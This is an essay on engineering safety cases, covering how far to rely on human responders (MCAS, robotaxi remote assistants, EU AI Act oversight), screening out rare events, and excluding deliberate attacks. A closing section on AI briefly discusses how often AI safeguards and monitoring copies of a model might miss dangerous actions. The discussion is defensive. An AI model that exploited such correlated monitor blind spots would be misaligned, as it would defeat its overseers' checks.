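- They would readily recognise the problem and could counteract it with the normal flight controls, without a specific procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the force on the controls, for example by re-trimming.
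- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

On this basis Boeing classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure could reduce control or redundancy, or increase the crew's workload. This classification determined which safety requirements the systems supporting MCAS had to meet, so the assumption about pilots affected the aircraft's design as well as the estimate of its risk.

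Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column become heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a faulty angle sensor, because it wanted to test the response to the movement whatever its cause. But a faulty sensor can also trigger alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Dana Schulze, NTSB's director of aviation safety, told reporters that this was "the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator", according to HeraldNet. After Boeing revised MCAS in 2016 for flight at lower speeds, pilots assessed it again in a simulator, and the class stayed the same.

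A left-hand sensor then gave false readings on three flights.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first accident | Countered several nose-down movements, switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, then off again when the problem returned | Landed using manual trim |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few | All 189 people died |
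| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Countered the first movement in part and the second in full, then apparently switched off the electric trim and later restored it | All 157 people died |

The first crew showed that pilots could save the aircraft, but they found the remedy only after several MCAS activations. Boeing had assumed pilots would act immediately. None of the three crews responded as its analysis had predicted.

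Warning pilots after the first crash did not prevent the second. In November 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered an expanded procedure that described the symptoms and required pilots to leave the electric trim off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cut-off switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The data suggest that the electric trim was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

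As with the reactor's alarm, the sensor fault that created the emergency also interfered with the safeguard. The reactor operator hears nothing, while the pilots received too many warnings at once. Boeing's simulator tests measured how pilots responded to a moving stabiliser, but the safety analysis depended on how they would respond to one during a stall warning.

Boeing's assumptions for the MAX were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. The NTSB therefore thought that other aircraft might have the same weakness. It also noted that a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

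The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. Two would require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider how every possible alert could affect pilots' responses, and to change designs, procedures or training where needed. Another was for the FAA to inform foreign regulators. Two more called for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for rules and guidance that use those methods. The last two called for standards for diagnostic tools that help pilots see which failure to deal with first, and then a requirement to install them.

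The FAA has since changed some of its rules, but its main revision, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), did not respond directly to these recommendations. It standardises how manufacturers assess aircraft systems and tightens the rules on hidden failures. It lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, dating from 1999, 2002 and 2014. The 2014 recommendation asked for guidance to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions about new technology. The manufacturers' own association, GAMA (2023), made 15 recommendations on topics including pilot response time and how to choose representative pilots. The FAA then aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, as Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*.

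Changes to the aircraft reduce reliance on the pilots. PolicyRisk (2025) summarises a US notice that will require new 737 MAX aircraft to have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed alerts. The requirement starts one year after the FAA approves the 737-10, the newest version. The better angle measurement helps without any action from the pilots, who must still realise that an alert is false for the shut-off to help.

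### Remote assistants for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no pilot, but its company still counts on people. When the car is unsure what to do, it can contact a remote assistant, who answers a question or approves a plan and usually does not steer. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks most robotaxis could not operate without this help. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, names four things that have to go right:

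1. The car recognises that it needs help. This is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
2. The assistant understands the scene, including anything important that happened before the call.
3. The assistant has enough time and control to resolve the problem.
4. The assistant gives the right answer, since the car may have no way to detect a wrong one.

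If each of these independently goes right 95% of the time, all four go right about 81% of the time. The safeguard then fails almost 1 time in 5, about twice as often as the reactor operator who barely met the company's target.

The fourth step failed in an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo had correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then queried a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Because the Waymo had already stopped, it would have been safer not to query the assistant.

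*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned in February 2026 said their cars can ignore bad advice. The Austin car did not ignore the bad advice it received. One failure doesn't show how often cars accept wrong answers, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene, which would help outsiders work this out.

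How often cars act on wrong answers depends on how many requests the fleet makes. Suppose assistants answer 1 request in 1,000 wrongly and the cars reject half of the wrong answers. A fleet that makes 20,000 requests a day would act on ten wrong answers daily, while one that makes 200 would act on one every ten days.

Markey's inquiry obtained some figures on latency, the delay in communication between car and assistant. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and his office warned that long delays could make advice out of date. But Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene, roughly a hundred times longer, so faster networks would do little to shorten the total delay.

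A company can also have too few assistants in an emergency. Suppose it has 50, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, and a power cut makes 600 cars ask for help at once. The last cars wait five and a half minutes before anyone looks at their requests. An average response time measured on ordinary days would not reveal this delay. Companies told Markey's office that a car that cannot reach an assistant in time will often pull over, but this assumes it can find a safe place to stop without help.

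The industry disputes that remote assistants have much responsibility for safety, and a consortium of its companies has argued that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as driving. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, replies that identifying a red light or a school bus is part of driving. An assistant whose answer changes what the car does has affected safety, and the company would have no reason to ask if the answer changed nothing. He adds that it would be unjust to blame an assistant whose job made mistakes inevitable.

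Koopman is right about this, so a company whose safety case takes credit for remote assistants resolving difficult situations should also count the accidents that their wrong answers could cause. No US federal standard covers remote assistance yet, although NHTSA opened a public docket in July 2026 on new guidance that includes it, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

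Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design all high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties apply from the same postponed dates as Article 9.

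Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applications, and a recruiter checks 240 rejections in an eight-hour day, which gives her two minutes for each. If 12 of the rejections are wrong and she catches 90% of them, about one suitable applicant is still wrongly rejected each day. If she catches 30%, about eight are. She has the same override button in both cases, so the button alone cannot justify assuming that she catches 90%.

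For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly confirms 1 false match in 10, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm 1 in 100. But both reviewers see the same two photographs, and some pairs of faces look alike to almost everyone. If 5% of false matches fool both reviewers every time, and each still wrongly confirms 1 in 10 overall, both will wrongly confirm about 1 in 19, so the second reviewer adds much less protection than if their errors were independent.

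### When to give credit for a human response

The makers of the hospital robot should rely on the nurse to prevent harm only in ways that she can manage in practice. She needs enough time, and 1.6 seconds is very little for someone who may be carrying a tray. She also needs information, but if the puddle is hard to see, she may not realise that the robot will take longer than usual to stop.

Training has to match the task and reach everyone who does it. A one-hour course for permanent staff won't help a temporary nurse on her first night. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas and need only a local driving licence, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. That licence may not show that they know when American drivers must stop for a school bus. Working in America doesn't guarantee the right answer either, since the assistant in the Austin incident was in Michigan.

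The nurse must also have the authority to act. If the robot is carrying urgent medicines and her manager complains about every late delivery, she may hesitate, and a one-second delay would use up most of the time she has to stop it. The hospital could make her less likely to hesitate by telling staff that nobody will criticise them for stopping the robot unnecessarily.

The makers then need to test whether night nurses can stop the robot in time under realistic conditions. Engineers who know the robot well are poor substitutes for these nurses, and a nurse who knows that a test is about to start will react faster than one who doesn't. If 29 nurses each face the situation once and all stop the robot in time, the makers can be about 95% confident that nurses fail less than 1 time in 10. If one nurse fails, they need 46 trials in total, with no other failures, to reach the same confidence. To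 claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, they would need 299 trials without a failure, so a few demonstrations can't support a safety case that assumes a person is this reliable.

A similar test could work for people who check AI output all day. A robotaxi company could occasionally send its assistants a recorded scene with a known answer, such as a school bus with its lights flashing, when no moving car depends on the reply. It could do this during both busy and quiet shifts, and include scenes in which the car's suggestion is wrong. The company could then use the measured error rate in its safety case.

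If the nurses fail their test, the makers should stop counting on them in the safety case and find another way to reduce the risk. They could cap the robot's speed, for example, which shortens its stopping distance whether or not a nurse is watching.

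## Leaving out events judged too rare

The hospital robot has two brakes, and a speed cap helps little if both fail at once. Its makers left this failure out of the safety case because they judged it too rare to analyse.

Rarity can be a good reason to leave an event out of a safety case. A meteorite could come through the ceiling and knock the robot into a patient, but nobody expects the makers to test for that. However, the judgement that an event is too rare depends on an estimate of its probability, often when it has never happened, and on how the analysts divided up the possible events before estimating how likely each one was.

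### How screening works

A screening criterion is a frequency or consequence below which analysts drop an event from further analysis. Screening by frequency has four steps, shown here with invented numbers for the robot:

1. The analysts list the events that could cause harm, including the failure of both brakes on the same day.
2. They estimate how often each event happens. If each brake fails on 1 day in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 day in 100 million.
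3. They compare the estimate with the criterion, which here is 1 day in 10 million.
4. They drop the event because it is ten times rarer than the criterion, and record the reason.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the brakes fail independently. If 1 brake failure in 100 comes from a fault in the circuit that controls both brakes, both fail on about 1 day in a million. That is ten times as often as the criterion allows, so the makers would have to analyse the double failure.

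Analysts need a cutoff because they could list conceivable events forever. Ideally, an event below the cutoff is too small a part of the total risk to change anyone's decision. *Screening of Other External Hazards* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the cutoff for older American reactors. Analysts can drop an external hazard, such as a solar flare, if it would damage the reactor core less than once in a million years. For plants that want to use risk estimates to justify certain changes, the limit on core damage from all causes is once in 10,000 years. A dropped hazard therefore accounts for less than 1% of that limit.

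### Criteria in nuclear power and aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Evaluation of Potential Accidents* (1981), a plan for the agency's reviewers, sets out a criterion for accidents at nearby factories, railways and military sites. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain* (2001) contains the rule for a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada. The aviation figure below comes from Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, and the other two come from Fiely and colleagues.

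| What analysts screen | Criterion for each event |
|---|---|
| Accidents near a US reactor that would expose people to more radiation than the guidelines allow | About 1 in 10 million per year |
| External hazards that would damage the core of an older US reactor | 1 in 1 million per year |
| The same hazards for a newer reactor with a much lower risk of core damage | About 1 in 100 million per year |
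| Events that could affect waste at Yucca Mountain | 1 in 100 million per year |
| Catastrophic failure conditions in a large aircraft | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |

The NRC acknowledges that the probability of an unprecedented hazard is hard to estimate accurately, so its reviewers have to use judgement. They can accept an estimate of about 1 in a million per year, ten times the usual criterion, if reasonable qualitative arguments show that the realistic figure is lower.

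The chance that an excluded event will happen depends on the length of the period assessed as well as the annual rate. NRC described an earlier version of the Yucca Mountain cutoff as 1 chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. The present wording, from 2009, expresses the same rate as 1 chance in 100 million per year. But part of the assessment now covers a million years, and an event at the cutoff has about a 1% chance of happening in that time.

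The Department of Energy, which would run the repository, must leave events rarer than this cutoff out of its main assessments. In the groundwater assessment, it must also leave out "unlikely" events, which have a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 per year. An event near the top of that range has almost a 10% chance of happening over the 10,000 years that the groundwater standard covers. The same event still counts in the assessment of the radiation dose to a person living nearby, so readers need to know which assessment a result comes from.

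Comparing criteria requires converting them to the same units. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is about 1 in a billion per flight hour, or about 3 in a million per year for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. That is about 30 times NRC's figure for accidents near a reactor, although "1 in a billion" sounds much stricter. Verbal labels can't be compared directly either. "Extremely improbable" in aviation means about 1 in a billion per flight hour, while one method in NRC guidance counts an event as "highly unlikely" if its probability is below 1 in 100,000 per year.

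Aviation also limits what designers may leave out because it is rare. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), designers should assume that any single component can fail during any flight, however improbable the failure. The aircraft should still be able to fly and land safely. Designers can leave out a combination of failures if they show that it is extremely improbable. The FAA cancelled this circular in 2024, but the replacement still refers to a "no-single-failure requirement". If the robot had only one brake, its makers could not leave out brake failure under such a rule by arguing that it is rare.

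### How rare events add up

Suppose analysts identify 200 ways for an accident near a reactor to cause a serious release, each with a frequency of 5 in 100 million per year. Each is half the criterion of 1 in 10 million, so the analysts could drop all of them. Together, they have a frequency of

200 × 5/100,000,000 = 1/100,000 per year

which is 100 times the criterion.

An analyst can produce this result by dividing one event into many. Suppose a railway passes the reactor, and once in 100,000 years a derailment would release enough toxic gas to disable the control room and lead to a serious accident. As one event, this clearly fails the test. The analyst then treats each combination of ten chemicals, four seasons and five stretches of track as a separate event. This makes 200 events, and if they are equally likely, each passes.

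The analyst may have honest reasons for calculating the parts separately. Chlorine and ammonia behave differently when they leak, and the wind may blow towards the plant only in winter, so separate calculations could well make the total more accurate. The mistake is to apply the criterion to each part instead of to the total.

Fiely and colleagues, who work for the reactor maker Westinghouse, divided meteorites into 17 size ranges and estimated how often meteorites in each range would hit close enough to damage a newer reactor. Sixteen of the ranges fall below the cutoff of 1 in 100 million per year, but the range from 25 to 50 metres across is at about 3 in 100 million. Splitting that range into four equally likely parts would put all 20 resulting ranges below the cutoff. They instead added up the frequencies, got more than 6 in 100 million, and concluded that they could not exclude meteorites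 without further analysis.

In its review plan, NRC guards against leaving out rare events one by one when their combined frequency is high enough to matter. In its example, a factory, a railway, a road and shipping each have about a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing a shock wave stronger than the plant is designed to withstand. Each risk might be acceptable alone, but NRC warns that the total could justify extra protection. If a company proposes a standard reactor design with a separate criterion for each kind of accident, reviewers should also require a limit on the total.

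Criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in the buried waste, was a known hazard at Yucca Mountain. *Screening Analysis for Criticality Features, Events, and Processes for License Application* (2004) reports the total probability of criticality from the events analysed and excludes the hazard because that total is below the cutoff. Splitting the hazard into more events would not have changed the result, because the cutoff was applied to the total, though a reader could still dispute the estimates.

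Aviation limits the total risk from catastrophic failures by setting a limit for each failure condition before anyone analyses the aircraft. According to Sofema Aviation Services, the original target was 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all catastrophic failure conditions together. Nobody could check an aircraft against this target until they had analysed every system, so the people who set the limit arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft has about 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share, 1 in a billion per flight hour. If an aircraft has 300 conditions, all at the limit, the total is three times the target.

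A limit on total frequency still doesn't distinguish a small accident from a large one. Two events might each have a frequency of 5 in 100 million per year, but one would kill a single worker and the other 10,000 people. Some criteria therefore consider consequences too. For older American reactors, analysts can drop a hazard that happens less than once in 100,000 years only if it also has less than a 1 in 10 chance of damaging the core if it occurs. Material on waste repositories published by the NRC recommends leaving out a way for waste to escape only if calculations show that the omitted releases make no substantial difference, individually or together.

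Fiely and colleagues argue that these checks can become excessive. The cutoff for external hazards depends on a plant's baseline risk, so a reactor that is 100 times safer has a cutoff 100 times lower. The meteorite hazard is the same, but ruling it out takes more work for the safer plant. Westinghouse sells such plants and would save money under looser rules. Still, the meteorite total is only about 3% of the core damage frequency of its AP1000 reactor, and the estimate is deliberately pessimistic, so more analysis might not change the design.

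One of their proposals is to leave out meteorites more than 1.5 kilometres across, because an impact that size would devastate the world whatever happened to the reactor. A reader can assess this argument about consequences without trusting an estimate of a few in a billion. It would not settle the matter, though, because impacts by smaller meteorites are still likely enough to exceed the cutoff.

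### When the analysis is more likely to be wrong

Adding up the frequencies correctly doesn't help if the estimates are wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) argue that a calculated probability is the probability of an event only if the calculation is sound. The underlying theory could be false, the model could leave out something important, or someone could make an arithmetic mistake. If any of these is much more likely than the event, the calculated figure is a poor guide to the real risk. Their test case was the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, for which physicists had calculated tiny probabilities of disaster.

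The argument uses the same sum as the robot on dry and wet floors, with "the analysis is sound" as the condition. Suppose analysts calculate that an accident happens once in 100 million years. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the accident happens once in 10,000 years. The overall frequency is

0.999 × 1/100,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/9,000,000 per year

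More than 90% of the overall accident frequency comes from the possibility of a flaw in the analysis. The analysts' figure easily meets a criterion of 1 in 10 million, but the overall figure, which includes the chance of error, narrowly fails it. More detailed modelling might reduce the calculated frequency to 1 in a trillion, but the overall figure would still be about 1 in 10 million. An independent review that caught nine in ten flaws would reduce the overall figure to about 1 in 50 million.

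This argument is weakest in its numbers for a flawed analysis, because nobody knows exactly how often safety analyses are wrong or how dangerous the system is when they are. If someone could always assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, no analysis would justify leaving out a dangerous event, even the meteorite in the hospital. Other evidence can keep the second term small. For example, people have long kept records of hospital accidents, and meteorites would appear in them if they were a common cause.

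Engineers can also reply that they often use bounding estimates instead of best estimates. A bounding estimate combines pessimistic assumptions to get a figure that the true frequency should not exceed. If that figure meets the criterion, the exact value doesn't matter. In the meteorite calculation, Fiely and colleagues assumed that a 100 mph wind would damage the plant, although newer plants can probably withstand more.

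This is a good reply when the inputs are uncertain but the analysts understand how the accident would happen. It is weaker when they might be wrong about what is possible. The British Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* gives the example of a Japanese earthquake whose magnitude experts had not thought possible on that part of the fault. A bounding estimate based on the largest earthquake they considered possible would have been too low. The review also warns that experts may dismiss an improbable idea because their colleagues find it improbable, and recommends consulting outsiders from several disciplines.

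The solar flare calculation shows how much can depend on the model. No flare above the largest observed has occurred in 400 years of records. Fiely and colleagues use a standard formula that adds half an event to the number observed, which gives

(0 + 0.5)/400 = 0.00125 per year

or once in 800 years. They then multiply this by a chance of 1 in a million, or less, that the reactor core would be damaged if the flare cut off outside power and disabled control systems. The result is about 1 in 800 million per year. The historical record supports only the first factor. If the second were really 1 in 1,000, core damage from such flares would exceed the cutoff for newer reactors more than 100 times over.

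NRC has a useful check. If a model can also predict the rate of an observed accident, reviewers should compare that prediction with the record. If a railway accident model predicts one derailment a decade on a line that has had six in a decade, reviewers should not trust its estimate that toxic gas will be released once in 10 million years.

### The battery in the Boeing 787

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. A mechanic then saw flames at the battery of the auxiliary power unit, the small engine that supplied the aircraft's electricity on the ground. No passengers or crew were on board, according to NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*. On 16 January, a battery caught fire on an All Nippon Airways 787, FlightGlobal reported. Regulators grounded all 787s worldwide.

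The NTSB concluded that a short circuit inside one cell of the Boston battery made that cell overheat uncontrollably, and that the overheating spread to adjacent cells. Boeing had included short circuits in its safety assessment, but assumed that the damaged cell would only vent, releasing its contents without a fire, and that the other cells would be unaffected. *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a post on a system safety mailing list, quotes the NTSB's finding that the assessment did not explicitly discuss this assumption or give the engineering reasons for it.

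The assumption removed the fire from the analysis without anyone having to show that it was rare. An analyst who believes that a short circuit affects only one cell has no reason to estimate how often it will spread to eight. The FAA's single-failure rule does not prevent this mistake, because it requires designers to assume that the cell fails but still leaves them to work out what happens next.

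Two battery fires in nine days were strong evidence against any claim that such fires were rare. Even if 100 aircraft had flown around the clock between the two fires, they would have logged fewer than 22,000 hours. If a battery fire happened once in a million hours, the chance of a second one in that time would be about 2%. The fires might still have been a coincidence, but it would have been reckless to keep flying on that assumption.

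In February 2013, the NTSB's chair said that several assumptions behind the certification of the Boeing 787's battery had proved wrong (AIN, *U.S. Authorities Find 787's Certification Assumptions Unsound*, 2013). The NTSB's final report blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA for not noticing. The report also found that manufacturers had too little guidance on how to identify and justify key assumptions (AIN, *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire*, 2014). The NTSB made 18 recommendations with the report, having already sent the FAA five about battery tests and the certification of new technology.

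If the assumption had been written down, reviewers could have asked Boeing to test it by short-circuiting one cell of a complete battery under realistic conditions and seeing whether the other cells caught fire.

The FAA did not issue the guidance the NTSB wanted until 2024, when it published its rule on aircraft systems. The accompanying circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), has a section on justifying assumptions, data sources and analytical techniques. Manufacturers don't have to follow the circular if they can comply with the rule in another way. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, similarly expects a safety case to identify areas of significant optimism and uncertainty, as well as the likelihood of each significant fault.

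### Frequency cutoffs for AI

An AI developer who wanted to use a frequency cutoff would first have to define the event and the unit of exposure. For a chatbot, a possible criterion is "harmful advice in fewer than 1 conversation in a million". But a chatbot that has 5 million conversations a week could give harmful advice in four of them every week and still meet this criterion, so the developer would also need to limit the total number of harmful conversations.

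About 3 million test conversations without a failure would give the developer 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in a million, provided that the tests resemble real use and reviewers recognise harmful advice. This would be expensive but possible, though the developer would have to consider whether the results still apply each time it changes the model.

The record is almost useless for estimating the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened. Applying the solar flare formula to a model that has been in use for six months without a catastrophe gives 0.5/0.5, or one catastrophe a year. Six months is far too short to show that the rate is below a cutoff of 1 in 10 million per year, though the estimate of one a year should not be taken as a forecast. Combining the records of many models would add some years, but a new model may be able to do things that none of the earlier ones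 could.

The developer could try to calculate the frequency from its parts, as nuclear engineers do, for example by multiplying the chance that a model attempts a dangerous action by the chance that each safeguard misses it. But Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's objection applies strongly here, because researchers have much less experience of how AI systems fail than engineers have of how pumps and valves fail. The safeguards may also fail together, for instance if a second copy of the model checks the first and shares its blind spots.

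As of 2026, no AI developer or regulator appears to have adopted a frequency cutoff comparable to the NRC's. Some AI laws set thresholds for severity, such as a number of deaths, but these don't specify how rare an event must be before a developer can ignore it.

Near misses could supply some of the missing data. The Blackett Review recommends that the British government include them when it reviews risks. If safeguards block a dangerous action 40 times in a year, the developer can calculate a rate even though nobody was harmed. It can also check its model against that rate, much as NRC's reviewers would check a model against known accidents.

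Established industries have ways to keep a hazard in the safety case when nobody can calculate how rare it is. The FAA excludes some cabin safety equipment, including emergency lighting, from its usual probability analysis because too many different things can lead to an evacuation. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. At Yucca Mountain, analysts should not exclude an important parameter simply because it is hard to quantify precisely.

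An AI developer could borrow the single-failure rule from aviation. The developer would assume that any one safeguard fails, whatever the estimated probability, and show that the others still prevent serious harm. If switching off one filter in a test lets the model complete a dangerous task, the developer can fix the problem without knowing how often the filter would fail in use.

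## Leaving out deliberate attack

A design that tolerates any single failure protects people when one of the hospital robot's brakes wears out, but it does much less when an intruder takes over the robot's software and disables both brakes at once. The robot's makers left the intruder out of their safety case, reasoning that security has its own case, and for decades most safety engineers would have done the same.

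Safety cases have left out deliberate attack for a technical reason. Engineers can measure how often pumps and brakes fail, but there is no comparable rate for a person who wants to cause harm. Ten years without an attack may mean only that nobody has wanted to attack, and an attacker can study the system, wait for a good moment and change his plan when the makers fix a weakness.

Security also had its own staff, who kept much of their work secret because a list of a plant's weak points could help an attacker. This secrecy conflicts with the open reading and criticism that improve a safety case. Companies also expected the state to defend them against the state's enemies, since a power company has no means of stopping an attack by military aircraft.

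### The American rule on enemy attack

The clearest written exclusion of this kind is NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13, 1967), which NRC inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission. Under this rule, an applicant for a reactor licence does not have to provide design features or other measures "for the specific purpose of protection against" attacks, including sabotage, by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. The exclusion also applies to companies that seek approval of a site or a standard design.

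Plants still have some protection against attack despite the exclusion. A thick concrete containment built for accidents may also help in an attack, although the applicant doesn't have to design it for that. Operators must also defend their plants against some attackers. As Judge Sidney Thomas noted in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), NRC has required security plans since 1977. Each plan must protect the plant against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers' numbers, training, weapons and tactics.

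The NRC left aircraft attacks out of this description, even after 11 September 2001. Its *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) gives two reasons: private guards with legal weapons cannot reasonably stop an airliner, and such an attack resembles the enemy action that 10 CFR 50.13 already excludes. In a news release, the NRC (2009) said the federal government was responsible for preventing the impact.

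NRC still required plants to address the consequences of an attack. In February 2002 it ordered operating plants to prepare for large fires and explosions from any cause. The 2009 rule requires designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. They must show that, with less reliance on operators, either the core stays cooled or the containment stays intact, and either the spent fuel stays cooled or its pool stays intact. They can do this without a failure rate because they don't have to estimate how often anyone will attempt such an attack.

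### A requirement that may lapse

The aircraft rule will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless NRC extends it. NRC added this date in *The Sunset Rule* (2026), in response to a presidential order on deregulation. It has promised a full analysis of costs and benefits, with public comment, before it removes the rule.

NRC argues that the rule always went beyond the adequate protection the law requires. Airport security and stronger cockpit doors have made an attack less likely. Many companies now propose small reactors that may not need the massive containment of older designs, and protecting these reactors against an airliner could cost far more than NRC assumed in 2009.

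NRC also points to other rules that will remain, which require operators to plan for large fires and explosions and applicants to assess aircraft accidents. Several commenters objected that the fire plans cover the response after an impact, whereas the aircraft rule influences the design. NRC conceded that the two rules have "slightly different objectives".

The assessment of aircraft accidents is an even weaker substitute. A reactor far from any airport or flight path may have such a low rate of accidental crashes that analysts can screen the hazard out. But they can't use that rate to estimate the likelihood of a deliberate crash, because a hijacker chooses the target.

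NRC may be right that small reactors would release less radioactive material, and that some protection would cost too much. But designers would need to analyse an impact on their particular reactor to know whether this is true of it. In 2009, NRC considered "improvement in knowledge" the rule's key qualitative benefit. If the rule lapses, some designers will no longer have to find out how their reactor would respond to a deliberate impact.

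### Two courts on whether to study terrorism

Two American appeals courts have considered whether the NRC can leave terrorism out of its environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of their actions but does not dictate what they decide. Neither case was about whether a plant had to withstand an attack.

The first case concerned a spent fuel store at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. NRC licensed the store without considering the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on it. A local group and others challenged the decision, and in 2006 the Ninth Circuit ruled in their favour on the environmental question. Judge Thomas, who wrote the opinion, rejected each of NRC's four reasons for leaving out those effects.

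| NRC's reason | Thomas's answer |
|---|---|
| An attack is too remote a consequence of granting a licence | NRC gave no support for this, and was reviewing its own security "top to bottom" against the same threat |
| Nobody can determine the risk | NRC can study likely kinds of attack, weak points and effects without a numerical probability |
| The law does not require a worst-case analysis | The group wanted the range of likely effects, not only the worst |
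| Public reviews are unsuitable for sensitive information | Secrecy may change the procedure but does not remove the duty, and the public can still contribute information |

The answer about probability matters most for safety cases. Even if engineers can't estimate how often someone will attack the robot, they can work out what an intruder could make it do, whom it could injure and which safeguards would still work.

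After the ruling, NRC produced a supplementary assessment, and the group asked for a closed hearing with access to sensitive security information. The court refused in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), an opinion that Thomas also wrote. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), a case about the redevelopment of a Navy site in San Diego, the Ninth Circuit applied the 2006 ruling and found that the government had met its obligations.

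The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey. The operator wanted to renew its licence for 20 years, and the state wanted the NRC to study the effects of an aircraft attack first. Judge Roth gave two independent grounds for ruling against the state in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009).

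One ground was causation. Roth concluded that renewing a licence was too distant a cause of any harm from an aircraft attack. Such an attack would require a criminal act and a failure by every agency responsible for preventing it, and NRC has no authority over the airspace. The other ground was that NRC had already considered sabotage and concluded that the damage would be no worse than in a severe accident that began inside the plant. New Jersey offered no evidence that an aircraft attack would be different.

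Roth noted that Diablo Canyon involved a new facility and Oyster Creek an existing one, but also disagreed with the Ninth Circuit's legal test. The two rulings therefore left different rules in different parts of the country.

Roth's point about airspace is a good reason not to make NRC responsible for stopping the aircraft. It is a weaker reason to ignore what happens if the aircraft isn't stopped because, as Roth acknowledged, NRC does control whether equipment in the plant could withstand an accident. The comparison with severe accidents is more useful to someone writing a safety case. If the analysis already includes an accident at least as bad as any attack, the cause makes no difference to the consequences. But this holds only if the accident analysis assumes that enough safeguards fail together.

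### What an attacker does to the numbers

If the robot's two brakes fail independently, both fail on 1 day in 100 million. Suppose an intruder gains control of both brakes on 1 day in 100,000. Double failures are then about 1,000 times as frequent, and fitting more reliable brakes would hardly reduce that rate.

The figure for the intruder is also much less stable than the figure for the brakes, whose failure rate doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The intruder figure could rise sharply in a week if someone discovers a flaw in the software or develops a grudge against the hospital.

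An attack can also affect many robots at once. If the makers have sold 500, random failures would disable both brakes on one of them about once in 200,000 days, or roughly 550 years. An intruder who exploits a weakness they all share could disable the brakes on all 500 in one morning. The makers' estimate does not allow for this, because it treats each robot's failures as independent.

Attackers can also choose their conditions. The robot travels only 0.5% of its distance on wet floors, but an intruder could wait until it reached one, so the makers can't estimate the risk of a deliberate attack by multiplying the harm by 0.5%.

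The nurse's stop button may not help either. If it sends a request to software the intruder controls, the intruder can ignore it. The makers could instead wire the button to cut power to the motors directly and apply a mechanical brake. This would work whether the software had crashed or an intruder had taken it over, and the makers could test it without estimating the probability of either.

### Security in the safety standards

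Some safety standards now require engineers to consider attacks. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires a hazard analysis to cover foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent and unauthorised action. If the analysis identifies a reasonably foreseeable security threat, the 2010 edition recommends a separate security threat analysis.

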